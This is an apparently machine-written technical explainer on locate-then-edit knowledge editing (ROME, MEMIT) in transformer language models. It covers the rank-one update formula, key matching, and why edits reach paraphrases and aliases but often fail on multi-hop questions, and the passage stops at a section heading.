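# Why Edits to a Subject's MLP Layers Change Only Surface Recall in Language Models

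## What does it mean for an edit to change only surface recall?

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Language models get some facts wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining to fix a single fact costs far too much, and fine-tuning on the corrected sentence can teach the model that sentence and little else. Many researchers instead use *locate-then-edit* methods, which find the weights that seem to hold a fact and then compute a change to those weights. The best known are ROME, which edits one layer, and MEMIT, which edits several.

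After one of these edits, a model usually gives the new answer when asked for the fact itself, but its answers to questions that depend on the fact often don't reflect the change. A common explanation is that the edit rewrites one narrow entry in something like a lookup table and leaves unchanged the fuller representation of the entity that the rest of the model uses.

### The parts of a transformer

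A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Almost every current model is a transformer, which is a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in Llama-3-8B). For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector starts as little more than a code for the token and its place in the text, and each layer then adds to it twice.

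The first addition comes from attention, which carries information between positions. It runs in one direction only, so a token can take in information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. The second comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, write a layer's work at one position as a plain sum:

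h_new = h_old + a + m

Here h is the residual stream, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vector at "Space" cannot contain anything about "Needle". The last token of the name is the first position where the model can represent the whole entity, and whatever the model computes there can affect the answer only after attention moves it to the end of the prompt.

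An MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinearity turn the residual stream into a vector called the *key*. The second, the output matrix, turns the key into the *value* that the MLP adds back to the stream. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) This second step can be written as Wk = v, so the output matrix W resembles a memory that returns a value when given a key. Locate-then-edit methods treat it more or less literally as one.

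### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by running it on 1,000 factual statements with random noise added to the subject's name. They then restored internal vectors one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that token position, where restoring them recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a vector encoding the subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

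To edit a fact, ROME first records the key at the last subject token, averaged over short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new object, and adjusts the output matrix so that the key returns that value. The choice of site has held up reasonably well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried edits at several token positions and depths in newer models and again got the best results from early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token.

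### Seven questions about one edit

The example used throughout comes from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The original fact is the triple (Spain, capital, Madrid), and the edit replaces Madrid with Hartford, a city in Connecticut. The direct prompt and the two chains below are also from that paper, and the other prompts follow the same pattern.

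| Kind of question | Prompt | Answer if the edit carries through |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The capital city of Spain is | Hartford |
| Paraphrase | The city that serves as Spain's capital is | Hartford |
| Alias | The capital city of España is | Hartford |
| Another relation | The official language of Spain is | Spanish, as before |
| Reversed | The country whose capital city is Hartford is | Spain |
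| Chain that names Spain | The mayor of the capital city of Spain is | Arulampalam, the mayor of Hartford |
| Chain that implies Spain | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is | Hartford |

Surface recall means answering the direct question and its close paraphrases correctly. An edit changes *only* surface recall if the model answers "Hartford" to those questions but fails on questions that require using the new fact to work out something else.

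Making Hartford the capital of Spain is a strange edit, and some researchers would exclude it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) drops edits that make a city the capital of an unrelated country, on the grounds that they inject logically invalid information. The objection has some merit. The edit leaves it unclear whether Hartford is now in Europe, and a model can hardly fail a question that has no settled answer. But the strangeness is also useful. No model learned this fact in training, so when "Hartford" appears in an answer about Spain, the edit almost certainly put it there.

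"Surface" has a second meaning in this literature. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "surface compliance" to describe a model that generates the new answer but does not pick it when a multiple-choice question offers both the new and old answers. That is a failure on the edited fact itself, whereas the failures discussed here are on other facts that depend on it.

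### Benchmarks for the consequences of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits, which pairs each edit with questions about facts at most two steps away. Their worked example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six types of question:

- **Subject aliasing** asks for the edited fact under another name, such as the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson.
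- **Compositionality I** continues from the new object, as in the profession of Prince's sibling. The question about the mayor of Spain's capital is of this type.
- **Compositionality II** arrives at the edited subject from somewhere else, as in the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The Barcelona question belongs here.
- **Logical generalization** covers facts that follow by a rule. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's.
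- **Preservation** checks that a relation with several objects keeps its old ones, so that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity** checks facts about the subject that should stay put, such as who Prince's mother is.

The other standard benchmark is *MQuAKE*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023). Its questions chain two to four facts, and changing one or more of those facts should change the final answer. One of its datasets uses invented edits and the other uses real changes, such as a new British prime minister.

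### How large the gap is

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested several editors on 120 RippleEdits cases about well-known entities, resetting the weights after each edit. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Editor | The edit itself | Aliases | Chains from the new object | Chains with an implied subject | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | ROME | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
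| LLaMA2-7B | MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

When ROME edits LLaMA2-7B, the edit almost always succeeds, but the model almost never uses the edited fact when it has to work out the subject on its own. ROME scores near the top of this range on paraphrased prompts, with 0.81 on LLaMA2-7B and 0.80 on GPT2-XL in a separate set of 120 edits.

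The alias scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that edits are merely superficial. An alias is a different string of tokens, so an edit tied to the wording "Spain" should not be triggered by "España". Yet aliases score 0.73, while chains from the new object score 0.20 even though they contain the word "Spain". Familiar wording therefore doesn't separate the prompts that succeed from those that fail. Success seems to depend more on what the model must do with the fact once it has it, or on whether the prompt names the entity at all. The one exception in the table is MEMIT on GPT2-XL, where aliases (0.22) score slightly lower than chains (0.24), but only 55% of those edits succeeded in the first place.

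The alias result also holds on newer models. Park and Jo ran MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and scored only the edits that had succeeded. Both models scored 1.00 on aliases. Scores on chains from the new object reached 0.45 and 0.39, and scores on chains with an implied subject went as low as 0.00. In the original RippleEdits experiments, alias accuracy never fell below 86.8%.

How close the implied-subject score is to zero depends on the scoring method. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Under those rules, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL scored 45.2% on chains from the new object and 21.2% on chains with an implied subject. For the same well-known class of entities, Cao and colleagues report 0.24 and 0.00. Both papers find lower scores on implied-subject chains, but Cohen and colleagues' scores are much higher. Some of the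 zeros may come from chains that the model could not complete even before the edit.

*MQuAKE* gives a better idea of how much of the failure the edit causes, because it includes a score from before editing. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts the model GPT-J could recall, and GPT-J answered 40.5% of the resulting questions. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. Weak two-step reasoning explains why GPT-J missed most of the questions before editing, but not why its score dropped afterward.

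That 7.4% combines chains in which the edited fact comes first with chains in which it comes later. Zhang and colleagues separated them, using a locate-then-edit method called PMET on GPT-J. The model got 64.29% right when the edited fact was the first of two steps, so that the question named the subject, but 2.93% when it was the second step and the model had to infer the subject. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) divides the *MQuAKE* questions in the same way. The label "multi-hop" covers both cases, but a theory that explains the 2.93% may not explain results on chains that name the subject.

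### Results that complicate the picture

A model that fails a chain falls back on the old fact and answers "Madrid" only in a minority of cases. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers for each of three ROME-edited models, and the original answer accounted for between 20.5% and 27% of them. In the rest, the model either declined to answer, with text like "unknown", or gave a different wrong answer. An old fact left intact in another part of the network could explain the original answers. The other failures need a different explanation, perhaps that the edit disturbs the chain without completing it.

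An edit that is too narrow to carry through a chain of facts can also be too broad, changing answers about other relations of the edited subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited models about these other relations. In 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, the new object was more probable than the correct answer, as if "Hartford" were a more probable answer than "Spanish" to a question about Spain's official language. The figure for unedited Llama and Mistral models was about 2%.

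The third complication is that nearly all the scores above come from models that had to give the final answer straight away. Ye and colleagues put multi-hop questions to edited chat models as an ordinary user would and let them reply at length. With ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, against 6.4 without an edit, and it worked through the chain step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers. The gain was smaller for older models, where prompting GPT-J to reason in steps raised ROME's *MQuAKE* score from 7.4% to 19.9%. Writing out the steps may help because once a model has written "Barcelona is in Spain", the word "Spain" is in its text and the remaining question is a direct one. The failure to be explained is in reasoning that the model does internally, without writing the steps down.

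### The narrow-mapping account as three claims

The explanation sketched at the start, the narrow-mapping account, bundles together three claims.

1. **The update responds to a narrow set of keys.** Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe a ROME-style edit as a gate that opens when the input is the edited entity's representation and stays shut otherwise. On this view "The capital city of Spain is" opens the gate and the Barcelona question does not.
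2. **The entity representation that other relations read is unchanged.** After the edit, the vector at "Spain" should carry the same information about language, currency and continent as before. ROME's designers aimed for something like this: the search for the new value includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Spain is a".
3. **Reasoning chains use that unchanged representation, or other stores of the same fact.** Zhang and colleagues argue for a version with other stores, in which deeper MLP layers keep their own record of Madrid and the model consults them when it has to infer the subject.

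Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An update could respond only to Spain and still push "Hartford" into answers about Spain's language, and the leakage that Ye and colleagues measured is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The first two claims could also both hold while chains fail because the model was already poor at two-step questions. Yao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered only 27.0% of one set of *MQuAKE* questions before any edit, against 17.6% after ROME. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the other two, and each needs its own test. The following sections provide those tests, starting with what the weight change does and which prompts it reaches.

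## What does the weight update change, and which prompts does it reach?

A ROME edit changes a single matrix, the output matrix W of one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, this matrix turns a key of 6,400 numbers into a value of 1,600, so it has about ten million entries. An edit alters nearly all of them, but its only effect on the matrix's output is to add a multiple of one fixed vector to the old value for each key. The multiple depends on how well the key matches the one ROME recorded for "Spain". Whether an edit reaches a prompt therefore depends mostly on whether the prompt produces a matching key.

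### How ROME computes the change

ROME needs a key, a value, and a matrix that connects them. Meng and colleagues average the key, k*, over 20 random texts because the key at "Spain" varies with the words before it. Without these texts, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding longer texts made almost no difference.

Gradient descent finds the value, v*, with all the weights frozen. The search puts a trial vector in place of the MLP's output at "Spain", runs the rest of the model on the edit prompt, and adjusts the vector to make "Hartford" more probable. The loss also includes the penalty that protects "Spain is a", which is a KL divergence. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. If the penalty is near zero at that point, "Hartford" has a probability of about 95%.

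The loss has no term for Spain's language, its currency or the mayor of its capital. Any vector gives a low loss if it makes the model produce "Hartford" on this one prompt and doesn't change its predictions after "Spain is a".

The last step is to change W so that k* returns v*, while other keys return roughly what they did before. Stack the keys that the layer already handles as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that solves

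minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that W is already the best fit for the old keys and values. A least-squares fit satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the condition for the best fit becomes ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second, and write C for KKᵀ. This leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
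4. Put this into the constraint Ŵk* = v* and solve for Λ, which gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Nobody can list the keys that a trained model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that they collected from Wikipedia text, using every token and not only names. C records how strongly keys vary in each direction. (Only its proportions matter, because any constant factor cancels out of the formula.)

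The assumption in step 1 is a doubtful description of training, but the formula doesn't depend on it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same update from a different goal, which is to keep the layer's output on the old keys unchanged.

### How MEMIT spreads the change over layers

MEMIT makes the same kind of change in several layers, and for many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector z that makes the model produce the new object when z replaces the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. The weight changes then have to add the difference between z and the current vector h. Starting from the lowest layer, each layer l adds (z − h)/(L − l + 1), where L is the last edited layer. So layer 3 adds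 a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 the whole remainder. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining difference after changing each layer.

Within a layer, MEMIT doesn't force the key to return exactly the target value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together, which gives the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the differences between their target values and the values the old weights produce, and C₀ is C times a large constant that sets how strongly the update preserves the old associations. For single edits, MEMIT and ROME perform almost equally. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to one layer, using a more stable variant of ROME, both scored 92.34 overall on GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.57 and MEMIT scored 89.51.

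### The share of the change that another prompt receives

Now let some other key k enter the edited layer. Multiplying it by Ŵ gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first term is the layer's output before the edit. The vector v* − Wk* is the full shift, and the fraction sets how much of it is applied to the new key k. The fraction equals 1 when k = k* and 0 when the two keys are orthogonal under C⁻¹. For a single MEMIT edit in one layer, the fraction has C₀ in place of C and an extra 1 in the denominator, so the edit shifts the output for k* by slightly less than the full amount.

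In a small example with invented numbers, C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1, so the fraction is the cosine between k and k*. A value has two coordinates, support for Madrid and support for Hartford, and the model answers with the city that has more support. Before the edit, every prompt about Spain's capital returns (3, 0). The edit sets v* to (2, 4), so the full shift is (−1, 4).

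| Key | Cosine with k* | Value before | Value after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k* itself | 1.00 | (3, 0) | (2, 4) | Hartford |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | (3, 0) | (2.2, 3.2) | Hartford |
| Weaker match | 0.50 | (3, 0) | (2.5, 2.0) | Madrid |
| Unrelated word | 0.04 | (0, 0) | (−0.04, 0.16) | No real effect |

In this example, the model answers "Hartford" whenever a key receives more than 60% of the shift. The layer itself has no such threshold, so a key that matches halfway receives half the shift. The open-or-shut gate that Yao and colleagues describe appears only later, when the model selects one answer.

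The edit adds the same vector for every key, varying only the amount, so it can't push towards "Hartford" for one relation and towards "Spanish" for another. ROME records its key at the last token of a name, but the edited matrix operates at every token of every text, so a word with no connection to Spain would also receive the shift if its key happened to match.

Real keys have to match more closely than the ones in the table, because C is far from the identity. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot and more weight to directions in which they hardly vary. This protects other facts, since few of them depend on a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, but it also makes the match more sensitive to small differences between keys. Take k* = (0.8, 0.6) and a paraphrase key of (0.96, 0.28), and suppose that keys in ordinary text vary ten times as much (in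 mean square) along the first coordinate as along the second. The cosine is 0.94, but the fraction is (0.768 + 1.68)/(0.64 + 3.6), or about 0.58, which would leave the answer at Madrid in the example above.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found this fragility in Qwen2.5-7B when edits changed several facts about one subject. Turning a statement into a question or an instruction barely changed the subject's key (cosines of 0.88 to 0.92) but moved the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut this to 17.4. C's protection may matter little in this setting, because keys for different subjects were almost perpendicular anyway, with a cosine of about 0.04. Their full method, which combines this replacement with another change, preserved unrelated facts about as well as the method it builds on (63.3% against 63.8%).

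### Words after the subject cannot change the key

The prompts "Spain's capital is" and "Spain's currency is" are identical up to and including "Spain". Because attention carries information only forward, everything the model computes at "Spain" is also identical, at every layer. Both prompts therefore produce the same key there at the edited layer, and the edit adds the same shift whether the prompt asks about the capital or the currency.

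In "The capital of Spain", by contrast, the relation comes before the subject, so attention can bring information about "capital" into the vector at "Spain" before that vector reaches the edited layer. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) state the general rule in *MEMIT-Merge* that the subject and the text before it determine the key. When they wrote every fact as "subject's relation is object", facts about the same subject had identical keys.

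All of this depends on the one-way attention of standard language models. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, use two-way attention. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that their first attention layer already mixes the relation words into the vector at every subject token. In such a model, "Spain's capital" and "Spain's currency" would produce different keys.

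ROME's own prompts put the relation before the subject in some cases and after it in others. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark to test the method, and one of its records changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the test paraphrases is "Gazi University is headquartered in".

The published formula for k* doesn't account for this difference. It computes k* from random text followed by the subject alone, and the method uses the full edit prompt only to search for v*. When the edit prompt is "The capital city of Spain is", the words "The capital city of" therefore don't affect k*. The edit prompt's own key differs slightly from k* as a result, so the constraint Ŵk* = v* doesn't strictly guarantee the new answer even on that prompt. In practice the two keys are evidently close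 enough, because nearly every edit succeeds on its own prompt. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) writes the formula with the full prompt after the random text, in which case k* would depend on the relation whenever the relation comes before the subject.

### Two edits to one subject collide

If two facts about one person produce the same key, edits to both should interfere, because a matrix cannot return two different values for one key. MEMIT's least-squares fit should settle near the average of the values it was given, so in a batch of ten such edits, each fact would get roughly a tenth of the shift it needs.

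Dong and colleagues tested this with 100 invented facts about a man called John Smith, and with a second set that had the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. On four models, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the edits with different subjects, but on 27% to 38% of the edits about John Smith. Success dropped sharply with as few as two facts in a batch and fell below 50% at ten. Fine-tuning, which doesn't work through keys and values, scored about the same on both sets. In further tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, success rose as the keys in a batch moved further apart.

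Sequential edits can also interfere with each other when they concern the same subject. Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to edit two facts about one subject in GPT-J, one after the other, and found that the two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1. The first edit survived much less often than when the second edit concerned a different subject. They saw the same interference with ROME, and in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2.

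Dong and colleagues' remedy was to search for a single value that would give the right object for all of the facts about John Smith, instead of a separate value for each fact. At batch sizes where ordinary MEMIT had fallen to about 50%, this version stayed above 90%. So one vector at the subject's position can carry several new attributes, and the relation has its effect after the edited layer, where later parts of the model can pick out the attribute that the question is about.

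### How well rephrased prompts match

A paraphrase that rearranges the words before the subject changes the subject's key. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and their co-authors measured this change in GPT-J by comparing the subject's key in the edit prompt with its key in a rephrased version, for 500 facts from *MQuAKE*. The average cosine similarity fell steadily with depth, from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

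The edits became less general at the same time. For two sets of facts, the table shows the share of rephrased questions about the edited fact that GPT-J answered correctly. The last column is from CounterFact and uses an easier test on the edit prompt itself, where the new object only has to be more probable than the old one.

| Edited layer | Rephrased questions, first set | Rephrased questions, second set | Edit prompt itself |
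|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 79.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 72.1% | 100% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 52.6% | 97% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 28.1% | 94% |

The deep edits still worked on their own wording but carried over to far fewer other wordings, as the fraction-of-shift formula predicts if the keys drift apart. The drift probably comes from attention, which has had more layers to mix the preceding words into the subject's vector. However, the evidence is only a correlation across layers. An edit at layer 20 also leaves fewer layers for attention to pick up the new value, which could hurt rephrased questions too. The measurement also uses the plain cosine, while the formula uses the cosine weighted by C⁻¹.

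In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the weighted version, k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is the numerator of the fraction, in LLaMA-2. They scaled it so that the original key scores 1. They then changed the prompt by replacing the subject's name with one of ten GPT-4o-mini rephrasings, shuffling the name's tokens, or adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

| Change to the prompt | Weighted similarity to the original key | ROME success | MEMIT success |
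|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Unrelated long passage | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Rephrased subject | Mostly below 0.4 | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Shuffled subject | Mostly below 0.4 | 13.0% | 30.0% |

The order is roughly what the formula predicts. The shuffled names are a slightly unfair test, since a scrambled name doesn't clearly refer to anyone and it may be correct for the edit not to affect it. The rephrased names matter more, and the edits succeed on them more often than the similarity scores suggest. In the invented example, a key with less than 40% of the shift would have kept the old answer, but ROME succeeded on 61% of the rephrased subjects.

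The likely reason is that the search for v* pushes the new object to a high probability, so a prompt can lose a good part of the shift before the answer changes. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this by adding random noise to v*. After an edit to a single fact, the model tolerated noise with an average length of about 93, several times the 26.1 by which rewording moved the layer's output. After a joint edit to several facts about one subject, the tolerance fell to about 23, and these are the edits that failed when the prompt was turned into an instruction. The comparison somewhat overstates how well single edits withstand rewording, because random noise spreads over many directions that don't affect the answer, whereas a poor key match removes part of the shift that does.

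### Why an alias often carries the edit

An edit to "Spain" usually carries over to "España", mostly because the two names produce similar keys. In Meng and colleagues' account of MEMIT, attention in the earliest layers gathers the name into one vector at its last token, and the MLPs then work from that vector rather than the raw tokens. If the vector for "España" already represents Spain by the time it reaches the edited layer, its key will resemble k*, and most of the shift will apply to it too.

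This also indicates when an edit should fail to reach an alias. The model might not know the name, or might not work out what it refers to until after the edited layer. Even a well-known name can fail if its words move the key too far. Yan and colleagues describe an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica but fails when the prompt contains "Republic of Slovenia". A model that can complete "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" surely knows the formal name too, and both names end in the same word, but the two extra words before it are enough to change the key.

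The variation in reported alias scores is consistent with this explanation. Cohen and colleagues, who report high scores, exclude questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, and therefore exclude aliases it doesn't recognise. Yan and colleagues' rephrasings include whatever GPT-4o-mini generated, and the edited model may never have seen some of these used as names.

The evidence so far is a correlation between keys and answers, but Yan and colleagues also intervened on the keys. They trained a small adapter to move the keys of rephrased subjects towards k*, without showing it the new object, and left the rest of the edit unchanged. ROME's success rose from 61.0% to 88.0% on rephrasings from the adapter's training set, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on new ones. The score for leaving facts about other subjects intact fell only slightly, from 96.1 to 94.6. Since a better match repaired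 many alias failures, this is good evidence that they happened because the key didn't match. About one in eight rephrasings still failed even when the adapter had trained on them, perhaps because their keys had still not moved close enough.

### Narrow in subject, broad in relation

The first claim of the narrow-mapping account, that the update responds to a narrow set of keys, is largely right about subjects. CounterFact tests this with deliberately hard cases, using other subjects that share the old object. After the edit to Gazi University, for instance, the model should still place other Turkish organisations in Ankara. On GPT-2 XL, the correct object beat the new one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and in 75.4% after ROME edits. On GPT-J, the figures were 83.0% and 78.9%. So the edits do affect neighbouring subjects, but rarely enough to change the answer.

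Yan and colleagues found exceptions by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys lie close to those of CounterFact subjects. The best match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe", and the best match for the BMW Z3 was one that ends in "The Toyota Celica". An edit to Jordan could therefore leak into text about Kobe Bryant. But these are the closest matches from a very large search, so they show that collisions exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. The published scores are also raw numerators, so converting them into shares of the shift requires the matching denominators.

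An edit to Spain's capital is stored under "Spain" rather than under "Spain" together with "capital", so it is not narrow with respect to relations. When the relation follows the subject, the key contains no information about the relation. When the relation comes first, as in "The capital city of Spain is", the key can contain some, but the subject seems to dominate, and ROME averages over random texts to make k* independent of context. Storing the edit by subject helps explain the leakage into other relations that Ye and colleagues measured.

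Applied to the seven prompts about Spain, the key-matching argument gives the following predictions.

| Kind of question | Does a key close to k* occur in the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Direct | Yes, at "Spain" |
| Paraphrase | Yes, with a somewhat different key if the words before "Spain" change |
| Alias | Usually, if the model recognises "España" early enough |
| Another relation | Yes, at "Spain", although the answer should stay the same |
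| Reversed | No, because the prompt names Hartford and not Spain |
| Chain that names Spain | Yes, at "Spain" |
| Chain that implies Spain | Not at any word in the prompt, because it names only Barcelona |

A poor key match is a plausible reason for failure on the reversed question and the chain through Barcelona, but it can't be the main reason for failure on the chain that names Spain. "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" contains the edited subject in a phrase that differs from the edit prompt by only a few words, and that much rewording usually does little harm to an edit at an early layer. The shift very probably reaches "Spain" in that prompt, and the model still tends to get the mayor wrong.

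## What do other relations read from the subject's representation?

An edit to Spain's capital changes the vector at "Spain", which the model also uses to answer questions about Spain's language, currency and continent. Whether those answers change too depends on what the later layers read from the vector. Most of the evidence on this comes from unedited models, where the standard account has two stages. In *enrichment*, MLPs in the early and middle layers add many attributes of Spain to the vector at the last token of its name. In *attribute extraction*, attention in later layers copies the requested attribute to the end of the prompt.

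### Evidence for enrichment and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out this account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by switching off parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly.

They first blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name in a band of neighbouring layers, and moved that band up through the network. When the band was in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the drop at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

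To see what the subject's vector contains by then, they used the *logit lens*, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one and lists the tokens it would make most likely. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's raw token vectors, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. The list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok", so the vector seems to hold loose associations as well as facts.

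Early MLPs supply most of this. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the subject's last token cut the score by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

To measure extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether attention's output at the end of the prompt had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention rate dropped to 30.2%. Extraction also depends on enrichment: when they gave later attention layers subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

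Attention does more than pass on whatever is most prominent in the subject's vector. Just before extraction, the answer's average rank in that vector was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens, but it ranked first in attention's output. A few very poor ranks could account for much of that average. The logit lens also misses information that isn't aligned with the vocabulary, so a rank near 1,000 doesn't mean that the vector encodes the attribute only weakly.

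### Reading a relation with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found a better way to read such attributes. For many relations, the model's whole computation from the subject's vector to its answer is close to

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object. Each relation r has its own matrix W_r and vector b_r, which are the same for every subject.

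To estimate them, Hernandez and colleagues took eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. For each example they computed the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. W_r is the average Jacobian, and b_r is the average of the remainder, o − Js. (In practice they multiply W_r by a constant greater than 1, because the estimate understates the size of the changes.)

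They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's for most new subjects. Maps that started from the raw vector of the name did much worse, which is further evidence for enrichment. For some relations, no linear map worked well. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map matched more than 6% of its answers.

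A map could match the answers without describing how the model produces them, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran it backwards. To turn Miles Davis from a trumpeter into a guitarist, they took o′ from a guitarist and solved for the change in s that would produce it:

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

They then added Δs to the vector at "Miles Davis" and let the model continue. This edit changed the answer most reliably for relations where the map also predicted the model's answers well (correlation 0.84).

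The same equation shows how an edit could change one relation without changing another. If an edit adds Δ to s, the output for relation r changes by W_rΔ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Spain's vector is (1, 1). The map for capitals uses only the first coordinate and gives Madrid if it is positive and Hartford if it is negative. The map for languages uses only the second coordinate and gives Spanish if it is positive and English if it is negative. Adding (−2, 0) changes only the capital, while adding (−2, −2) changes both the capital and the language. Either shift could meet the objective of ROME's search.

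Linear maps can also recover the true answer from a subject's vector when the model gives a false one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. This resembles the narrow-mapping account of edits, but here the falsehood came from elsewhere in the prompt. An edit writes the falsehood into the subject's own vector, so it is more likely to overwrite the old fact.

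### Relations that share what they read

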